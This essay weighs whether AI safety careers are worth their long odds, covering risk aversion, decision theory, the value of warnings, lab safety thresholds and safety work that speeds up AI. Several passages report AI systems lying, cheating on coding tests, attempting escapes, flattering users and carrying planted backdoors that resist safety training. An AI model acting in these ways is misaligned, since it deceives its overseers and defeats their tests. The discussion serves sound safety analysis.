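|---|---|---|
| Deaths if you buy medicine | 0 | 1,000 |
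| Deaths if you buy sirens | 10 | 910 |
| Lives you save with medicine | 10 | 10 |
| Lives you save with sirens | 0 | 100 |

Someone who dislikes gambling with their own impact buys the medicine, which is sure to save ten people. With the sirens, the worst possible year has 910 deaths instead of 1,000, so someone who dislikes bad outcomes for the town buys them.

A simple model of the first person scores each result by the square root of the lives saved, so each extra life adds less than the one before. The medicine scores √10, or about 3.2, and the sirens score 0.1 × √100, or 1. The sirens would have to save all 1,000 people to match the medicine's score. By the same rule, the global health career that saves 200 lives scores 14.1, while the AI career with a 10 in a million chance of saving 8 billion scores 0.9, although it saves 400 times as many lives on average. To tie, the AI career would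 need about a 1 in 6,300 chance of success, roughly three times the highest estimate for an ordinary newcomer.

### Why a policy that usually loses can be right

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith would rather take a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people than save one person for certain, and gives three arguments for this in *On expected utility, part 2*. One breaks the long shot into a series of coin tosses. If you think an even chance of saving two people is as good as saving one for certain, an even chance of saving four is as good as saving two, and so on, then after seven tosses, a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people is as good as saving one for certain. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better still, because it is more likely to succeed and would save more people. But this won't persuade the person with the square-root rule, who wants four times as many lives before accepting each toss, and so would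 want 16,384 after seven.

Another argument uses an urn of 100 numbered balls, where the long shot saves 1,000 people, including Bob, if you draw ball 1. Saving Bob on ball 1 is no better or worse than saving him on ball 2, since you are equally likely to draw either. So you can move Bob to ball 2, somebody else to ball 3, and so on until every ball saves ten people. You are now certain to save ten, which is plainly better than saving one.

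Carlsmith's last argument is about what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and you rescue one at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living. A 1% chance of saving everyone gives each person a 1% chance of living, so all 1,000 would want you to take it.

This is the most persuasive of the three, but it works only if the same people are in danger whichever option you choose. Suppose the global health career would save 200 of 2 million children who would otherwise die of malaria. Each child then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being saved by that career, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being saved by your work on AI. The children would want you to choose global health, while nearly everybody else would prefer AI.

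A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised the more practical doubt that in a real emergency, saving the one person might be right, because you can see how to do it and your 1% estimate may be wrong. Carlsmith accepts that real cases are messier than urns, but adds that low odds don't excuse failing. The outcome is still what matters, so you should keep trying to improve the odds.

### The conflict with benevolence

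In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean preferring whatever makes the world better. In one of their examples, a fair coin toss determines how good the world will be, and you can do nothing or choose one of two options. Here, option B's small bonus is set at 1.

| | Heads | Tails |
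|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A gives the world 10 or 20, depending on a fair coin toss, and option B gives it 10 or 21. Anyone who cares only about the world should choose B, which stochastically dominates A. But with neither option, the world would get 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so A adds 10 either way, while B adds 21 on tails and nothing on heads. Someone who is averse enough to making no difference will choose A, even though it gives the world worse prospects.

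The global health career is not dominated in this way, because it leaves the world slightly better than the AI career does if, as is likely, no catastrophe is coming. (Great uncertainty about the value of everything else in the universe could make it dominated, as in Tarsney's argument.) So the example shows that this attitude can mislead a benevolent person, but not that it misleads everyone who prefers global health.

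Greaves and colleagues also describe two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but causes a small harm, say a tenth as bad as a death. The risky project saves four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. Each prefers to be sure of saving someone, so both choose the safe project, and together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four people for certain.

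Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people who keep such a preference after seeing this do so because they want their own lives to have meaning, and feel that a sacrifice which changes nothing was wasted. They doubt that this makes sense for someone who hoped to find meaning through benevolence, since it would be more meaningful to be truly benevolent. They don't call the preference immoral, because benevolence may not be all that matters.

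The best reply is that people can hate wasted effort without being self-centred. If a foundation took millions of dollars from feeding children and spent them on a project with a 99% chance of achieving nothing, many people would object, though their own lives would be no less meaningful. They may think that actually causing something good is worth more than having had a chance to cause it. But if they object to a community wasting its efforts, they should want the community's combined efforts to reliably make a difference. Greaves and colleagues agree that Rio and Renzo would avoid the bad result if they cared about their joint impact, but ask why the group should include only two people rather than everyone.

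### Shares in what a group does

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10 in a million chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and their effects add up to remove one percentage point of risk. If they apply the square-root rule to their joint impact, AI safety scores 0.01 × √8 billion, or 894. Global health, where they would save 200,000 people, scores √200,000, or 447. AI safety therefore scores twice as high for the group, although global health would score about 16 times as high for each member deciding alone. AI safety scores higher once the group has more than 250 members.

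Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore your contribution to what a group does because it is small. In one of his examples, 1,000 wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and 1,000 people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will divide it equally among the men. Your pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, which is too little for him to notice. If everyone kept their water for that reason, the men would get nothing. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of the effects it has together with other people's acts, even if nobody can perceive the effect it has alone.

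Small contributions to a large total can have measurable effects, though often less than one for one. The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated in 2011 that when someone gives up one egg, production eventually falls by 0.91 eggs, and that when someone gives up a gallon of milk, it falls by 0.56 gallons. Lower demand reduces the price, so other people buy some of what you didn't.

Parfit also warned against taking credit for a share of the group's success. In his example, floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. A fifth person is ready to take your place. If you count your share of the miners as 25 lives, you will stay, and the ten will die. You should leave, because the miners will survive either way.

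If there were no fifth person, all four rescuers would be essential, and each could truthfully say that 100 people would have died without them. Those claims add up to 400 lives, though only 100 people were in the mine. With the fifth person ready to replace any one of the four, the total is zero. This is another reason, besides diminishing returns, not to estimate what you would add to AI safety by dividing the field's achievements by the number of people in it.

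### Choosing as if for people like you

If each of the five potential rescuers decides that the other four are enough and walks away, the miners drown. What you should do depends on what the others will do, and your own decision may be evidence of what they will decide.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, taking into account everything you could infer from it about the world. Suppose 1,000 strangers are considering the same arguments about AI as you, and your joining would be a reason to expect 50 more to join. If each person who joins lowers the risk by 10 in a million, your joining is a sign that the risk will fall by 510 in a million, or about 1 in 2,000. Under this theory, you should count the whole reduction, even though you never meet the other 50.

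Causal decision theory counts only what your act causes, so the figure remains 10 in a million. Its defenders point to cases where it looks foolish to do something because it would be a good sign. Suppose a gene gives people both a love of coffee and a weak heart, and coffee itself is harmless. Giving up coffee might be a sign that you lack the gene, but it can't remove the gene if you have it. Similarly, joining AI safety won't cause strangers to join unless they hear about it.

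Evidential theorists reply that if an exact copy of you were making the same choice in the next room, it would be strange to plan as though the copy might do the opposite. This argument is strong for an exact copy, but the strangers are not copies of you. You also know a good deal about your own inclinations before you decide, and once you have taken them into account as evidence about other people, you may learn little more from your final decision.

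Correlation matters less to the choice of career than it first seems, because it multiplies what you give up as well as what you achieve. If 51 people join AI safety, they save 4.08 million lives on average and give up 10,200 that they would have saved in global health, so the ratio is still 400 to 1. If the work does more harm than good, correlation multiplies the harm. Correlation matters more when a project needs a minimum number of people, or when you want to avoid making no difference and are willing to count what the others do as partly yours.

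### Adding the chance of harm

In the cases considered so far, the worst result of AI safety work is that nothing happens. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), by Laura Duffy of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, models projects that can also backfire. It compares nine ways to spend $1,000 on global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes.

Duffy applied several kinds of risk aversion. One gives extra weight to the worst states of the world. Two others concern your own impact and give you credit only if you avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. One of these gives extra weight to the lowest-ranked results, and the other gives extra weight to harms in proportion to their size. Another model gives you credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe, but gives more weight to pessimistic estimates of how much you lower it.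 This is a form of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds.

The scores are powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and −5 means a loss of more than 100,000 units. The units vary between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Kind of risk aversion | Risky existential-risk project | Cautious existential-risk project | Cage-free campaigns for hens | Malaria nets |
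|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Own impact, by rank | −5 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Own impact, by size of harm | −5 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Own effect on probability, mild | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Own effect on probability, strong | −5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| State of the world | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| State of the world, plus strong ambiguity aversion | −4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These figures assume that the benefits of averting a catastrophe last 10,000 to 100,000 years. If they last only 100 to 1,000 years, the risky project scores 3 without risk aversion, and its score is negative in the same four rows.

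If you want the world to avoid its worst outcomes, the risky project still ranks first, unless you are also strongly averse to ambiguity. If you want credit only for catastrophes you actually avert, even a little risk aversion puts the risky project below zero, and moderate risk aversion puts the cautious one there too. Someone neutral about risk would give up saving ten people for certain in exchange for a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If you would need at least a 3% chance, none of the existential-risk projects is advisable under the ranking model. The cautious project does well if you are content to have lowered the odds of catastrophe and are reasonably sure that you did.

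Difference-making risk aversion, or aversion to having no effect, can also change choices within global health. Rethink Priorities estimated that lobbying for road safety laws, with about a 24% chance of success, does as much good on average as malaria nets. Low to moderate aversion at least halves the value of the lobbying relative to the nets.

An older Rethink Priorities tool, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, shows how the negative scores arise. According to a forum comment, its default settings gave a very large AI safety project a 97.3% chance of having no effect. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being harmful, and a harmful effect would be three tenths as large as a good one. Out of 10,000 such projects, 9,730 would do nothing, 189 would help and 81 would do harm, so the average effect is good. Even so, the commenter reported that nearly all the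 risk-averse weightings gave negative scores.

One of those weightings follows the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose rule transforms the chance of doing at least as well as each result. A typical version raises that chance to the power 1.5:

*weight on success = 0.0189^1.5 = 0.26%*

*weight on harm = 1 − 0.9919^1.5 = 1.21%*

Three tenths of 1.21% is 0.36%, which is more than 0.26%, so the project is worse than doing nothing. If the project could only help or have no effect, no amount of this kind of risk aversion would make its value negative.

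The model's default settings are assumptions. Rethink Priorities also found that when the model allowed for a long future, the average value of existential-risk work could swing between positive and negative even with 150,000 simulated runs. The average took billions of runs to stabilize.

Rethink Priorities has used a newer model to guide a donor fund since May 2026. It uses the model to evaluate charitable funds under eight attitudes to risk, from neutrality to giving harms significant extra weight. It then combines the results across 14 moral outlooks and divides the money between global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The older model's settings for one imaginary AI project are therefore a poor guide to the organisation's current view.

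### When avoiding the worst counts against survival

Caring about the world instead of your own impact usually strengthens the case for preventing extinction, but not always. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies Buchak's rule to four possible futures, where one unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column again uses the power 1.5.

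| Future | Probability | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy years | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 | 3 in 100 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99% | 10^11 | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10^4 | About 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 | 15 in 100 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. Without risk aversion, the donation is worth about a billion happy years. Risk aversion gives the miserable future nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, despite the miserable future being 100 times less likely. Making both more likely then does more harm than good, and a charity that worked towards a painless end for humanity would score better than one that worked to prevent extinction.

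Pettigrew doesn't recommend giving to such a charity, and expects many readers to reject one of the premises instead. With these numbers, the conclusion requires a power above about 1.41. Someone that cautious would rather be certain of seeing 38 new species of bird than have an even chance of seeing 100.

The argument also assumes that a miserable life can be as bad as a happy one is good. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, without making the miserable one worse, a person using the power 1.5 would prefer to prevent extinction. That person would also soon change their mind if the donation made good futures more likely relative to bad ones, though someone more risk-averse might not.

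Pettigrew extends the argument to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. If a mountain guide is roped to seven companions, and three of the eight would rather turn back than risk serious injury, Pettigrew thinks the guide should turn back. By analogy, decisions about humanity's future should give extra weight to the more cautious of the people they affect. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, dispute that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk. They add that the case for considering them is weaker when it comes to future people, because our choices affect which people will ever exist. They also argue that we shouldn't hasten extinction even if a good deal of risk aversion is justified.

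For AI work, the force of the argument depends largely on which catastrophe the work prevents. One of Pettigrew's examples of a miserable future is a world in which a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else. The argument can count against research that prevents extinction but makes it easier for a few people to use AI in this way. Work that makes such an oligarchy less likely becomes more valuable as you become more averse to the worst outcomes.

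## What safety research is worth if it fails

Most people who do safety research will never find a technique that prevents a catastrophe. But somebody who tries to make a system safe and fails may learn that nobody should release it yet. If that stops the release, the failed project has still prevented a catastrophe. An estimate in microdooms should already include this possibility, so it shouldn't be counted again. It is, however, a reason to prefer long shots that would teach people something even if they failed.

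### The value of information

The decision theorist Ronald Howard worked out how to put a price on knowledge in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of information is how much better you can expect a decision to turn out because you learned something before making it:

*value of information = expected value of choosing after you learn − expected value of your best choice without learning*

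In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Learning that bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, because it lets the company improve its own bid far more. Information that wouldn't change any decision is worth nothing, however surprising it is.

Suppose a company has built an AI system with a 20% chance of being unsafe. Releasing a safe system is worth 10, releasing an unsafe one is worth −30, and holding the system back is worth 0. Without further research, releasing it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, so the company goes ahead. Suppose a free study would expose 30% of unsafe systems and never raise a false alarm. In 6% of cases, the company would learn that its system is unsafe, hold it back and avoid losing 30. This raises the expected value to 3.8, so the study is worth 1.8 even though it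 doesn't fix the system.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice made by an ideal decision-maker, someone who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the best option. Such a person can always ignore what they learn and do what they would have done anyway, so learning more doesn't make their choices worse on average. A true but misleading finding can still lead to a bad choice in a particular case.

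Good's proof applies to someone who chooses alone. When other people learn the same thing, they may change what they do, and everyone can end up worse off. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1971. Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other none, and neither knows which. Both would agree to share, so that each is sure of 50. If a forecaster announces the answer before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, and the other goes hungry.

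Something similar can happen in a race to build AI. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because two teams that know they are nearly level both have a strong reason to cut corners.

Safety researchers tend to share their results with people who have other aims. A company might use a finding to build stronger systems, or wrongly conclude that a system is safe because a study found nothing wrong.

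### What a warning is worth

For research that solves nothing but may show that a system is unsafe, the value is:

**chance the system is unsafe × chance the research shows it × chance the decision-maker then acts × loss avoided − cost of false alarms**

In the example above, the company always acted on what it learned. If there were only a 10% chance that it would, the research would be worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6% of the loss, leaving false alarms aside. The other rows of the table change only the chance that the company acts.

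| Chance the decision-maker acts | Value of the research, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 100% | 6% |

Even perfect research is worth nothing as a warning if nobody would act on it. But if 8 billion lives are at stake, 0.6% is still 48 million lives, or 6,000 microdooms. That is the value of the whole research effort, an average of 2 microdooms for each of 3,000 people. The next person to join would probably add less.

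False alarms do harm because the world goes without a safe system. Suppose the research wrongly flags 5% of safe systems as dangerous. A needless halt then happens in 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.4%, of cases. If a needless halt is a hundredth as bad as the catastrophe, the value of the research falls only from 0.6% to 0.596% of the loss from the catastrophe. Frequent false alarms could do more harm by leading people to ignore real ones.

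"Loss avoided" can also be much smaller than the whole loss, because a rival may release an equally dangerous system anyway. If that happens half the time, the 0.6% falls to 0.3%.

### What a failed project can teach

Some failures show only that one method doesn't work. In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can recognise. When the team tested whether these features helped to detect harmful requests, a much simpler detector did better on unfamiliar examples, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. Other researchers have good reason to act on a result like this even if no chief executive does, because they don't want to spend years on a dead end.

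A run of failures can suggest that the problem is harder than people thought. Suppose you think there is an even chance that the problem is solvable, and that if it is, each method has a 20% chance of working. One failure raises the chance that the problem is unsolvable only from 50% to 56%. Five failures raise it to 75%, and ten raise it to 90%. This assumes that the methods fail independently. If all ten rest on the same mistaken idea, you may learn little more from all of them than from the first.

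Researchers who fail to fix a problem can also learn how to detect it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and one kind taught the models to hide it better. A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that a simple check of such a model's internal activity could predict almost perfectly when it would misbehave. However, researchers had planted this fault deliberately, and one that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

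Other signs concern the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. An outsider could follow all three without knowing how to make a system safe.

### Anthropic's promise to sound the alarm

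Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is an essentially unsolvable problem and nobody should build very advanced AI. Anthropic's task would then be to supply as much evidence as possible that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop people from developing dangerous systems. By this standard, safety research that found no solution could still succeed if institutions acted on its evidence. But the paper also warns that the worst scenarios might look like good ones until very powerful systems exist, in which case the evidence would come too late.

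More recently, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes people can build AI safely, and says of the company that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the same sentence, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. The promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, and he doesn't tie it to any particular test result.

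Those leaders have strong reasons to stay optimistic. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down alone. If research found that the problem is unsolvable, the company would therefore have to give up the core of its business plan to act on that finding.

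### METR's assessment and the threshold

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently provided a test of how a company responds to evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

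Their main public measure, which combines scores on many benchmarks, gave a speed-up of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

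To double the pace of progress, researchers may have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because computing power also drives progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, so in a simple model the labour speed-up is the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up is now about ten times. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

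Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

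At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for misconduct by staff and AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, better attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports that outsiders review. None of these steps requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. In the same policy, it recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

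Some of the planned work was already under way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that by 6 October the company had finished building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against misuse, so the declaration can't have prompted that work.

It is tempting to conclude that METR's finding caused the declaration, but the dates make this doubtful.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
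|---|---|
| August | Anthropic publicly puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 12 August | METR's staff begin work at Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met |

In September, Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Three days before METR published, the company had also told investors that the threshold was close. When it declared the threshold met, it cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's staff had been inside the company for weeks by then and may have influenced its thinking, but there is no public evidence that they did.

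METR's effect on what the public knows is easier to establish. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of its August risk report that the acceleration had plausibly exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the company's February report for overlooking the possibility of such acceleration.

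On 30 November Anthropic went further than its policy required. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in a newsletter post, *AI*, that Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days.

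In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, compared with a year to a year and a half for six waits of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has acted, but a delay this short may avoid only a small part of the loss.

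### When companies heed a warning

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a clearer case of a finding that changed what a company did. After testing the model, Anthropic couldn't rule out that it would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous, but released it with stricter safeguards, including filters to block such help and better protection against theft.

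A month earlier, OpenAI had released an update to its model GPT-4o even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off, because the standard evaluations and trials with users looked good. The update flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, admitted that the release had been a mistake and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

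Companies don't always act on their own warnings. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both also released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public within the same fortnight.

Anthropic had written a rule before it tested Opus 4, and it could keep selling the model under that rule. OpenAI's testers had only an impression that something was wrong, while the numbers looked good. Acting on the June papers would have required a sacrifice that neither company wanted to make alone. These cases are far too few to calculate a percentage from, but a 10% chance of action looks too low for a safeguard that is easy to adopt and may be too high for a halt.

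### Warnings from weaker systems

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues against waiting for a warning that makes everyone take the danger seriously. AI systems have already lied, cheated on coding problems and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the general response has been indifference. Each incident is only a little worse than the last, so people will be used to such stories by the time an escape attempt succeeds.

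People might draw the wrong lesson even from a disaster. The supplement argues that a superintelligent AI wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt, so a disaster that people survive will almost certainly involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies might say that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. NASA's engineers could learn from the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967, because they understood every component and could trace the probable cause. AI developers can't trace the cause this way when a model misbehaves, and usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

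If that is right, the 30% chance of detection in the worked example is misleading, because research would miss the most harmful systems. Suppose half of the unsafe systems have ordinary faults, which research exposes 60% of the time but which cause only a tenth of the full loss. The other half always deceive their testers and cause the full loss. The average chance of detection is still 30%, but the research is worth only 0.06% of the full loss (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1), a tenth of the earlier figure.

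One reply is that researchers needn't wait for accidents. They can plant a dangerous fault in a weak model and see whether their methods find it, as Hubinger and colleagues did. They can learn something about deception this way before a system can deceive them on its own, though a stronger system might hide in ways nobody thought to test. METR's assessment didn't depend on catching a model misbehaving, because people can learn from a measured acceleration that they have less time, even if every model so far seems harmless.

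The record outside AI is also less bleak than the supplement suggests. The supplement points out that the world didn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after COVID-19. But in 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, the US government paused funding for some of that research for three years. In May 2025 it again moved to cut off funding for the most dangerous work. These restrictions were national and partly temporary, so they support a modest hope that warnings can change rules.

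A company's leaders could accept a warning that their system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and release it anyway, because they expect a rival to release something worse. Better evidence won't change that decision unless it also reaches someone who can restrain the rival, such as a government.

According to the supplement, warnings could help if people prepare for them. Governments and companies could agree in advance which result would trigger which response, and who would check it. In the worked example, raising the chance of action from 10% to 15% increases the value of the research from 0.6% to 0.9% of the loss. Raising the chance of detection from 30% to 35% increases it only to 0.7%.

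## Safety work that speeds up AI

Safety research can do harm even when it succeeds, if it brings dangerous AI closer and leaves people less time to prepare. A technique that makes a model better behaved may also make it more useful, so its developer earns more and builds the next model sooner. The technique may also remove a reason to hold back a release. Worry about AI draws money and talented people into the field, and some of those people end up building AI. People who feared what AI might do founded several of the companies that now lead its development.

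### Companies founded out of concern

OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit in December 2015. Their statement, reposted by the Future of Life Institute, said that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted there to be a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests when such AI came within reach. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers pledged $1 billion, according to *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015). But an institution can't lead AI research without advancing AI. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described much of its research in testimony to Congress as "pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities".

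Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic explains that safety researchers need the most advanced models because the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. It admits that this creates a difficult trade-off, since research done for safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology. Several of the founders had already advanced AI. In 2019 they worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and the same team then led the training of GPT-3.

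Astral Codex Ten added DeepMind to the list in 2022 because its co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007. The blog speculated that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers under cautious leaders, so that nobody would have to race. If so, OpenAI's founding defeated the plan by giving DeepMind a rival. Anthropic then raised $580 million, mostly from people convinced by its promise of safety.

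It is hard to say how much later AI would have arrived without these companies. Researchers at Google with no particular interest in safety invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so it would have existed anyway. But OpenAI scaled up language models aggressively, which Google at first chose not to do.

### Training on human feedback

The longest argument about safety work speeding up AI concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model trained only to predict internet text will continue whatever text it receives, and may answer a question with more questions. In RLHF, people compare several of the model's answers and pick the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first so that its answers score well with the second. The resulting model follows instructions and rarely insults people, so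 a company can sell it. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would make AI safer. He defends that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Most researchers had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so few took an interest in what might go wrong if people trained AI this way. Once a basic version existed, researchers could study its failures and build better methods on it, such as having AI help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone.

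As for the harm, Christiano argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway as its commercial value grew, and that simpler methods, such as having a model imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He added that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He estimated that this work sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years, which perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

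*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to others. Few people worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure to find such methods. The essay also argues that a small advance grows into a large one because progress compounds, and that the effects would quickly add up if every safety researcher excused their own share as small.

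The point about compounding needs care. Suppose AI capability doubles every year, and a safety technique makes systems 1% more capable today. The lead grows in absolute terms, but the time saved does not:

*time saved = doubling time × ln(1.01) / ln(2) = about 5 days*

That holds whether the dangerous level is two or twenty years away, as one reader of the essay pointed out in more general terms. Compounding matters more if the growth rate rises, as it may when AI speeds up AI research. If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, a 1% advance removes about 1% of the remaining time, which is 36 days when ten years are left and under four days when one year is left. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. This makes this model more plausible than it was in 2023 and gives some support to the essay's concern about early advances.

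### What ChatGPT and Bing suggest

In the comments on Christiano's post, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion in AI investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought the easy chat interface mattered more, and that people were surprised because they hadn't noticed how good the underlying models already were. They disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2 to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money sped up AI several times more per dollar than average investment, and that ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

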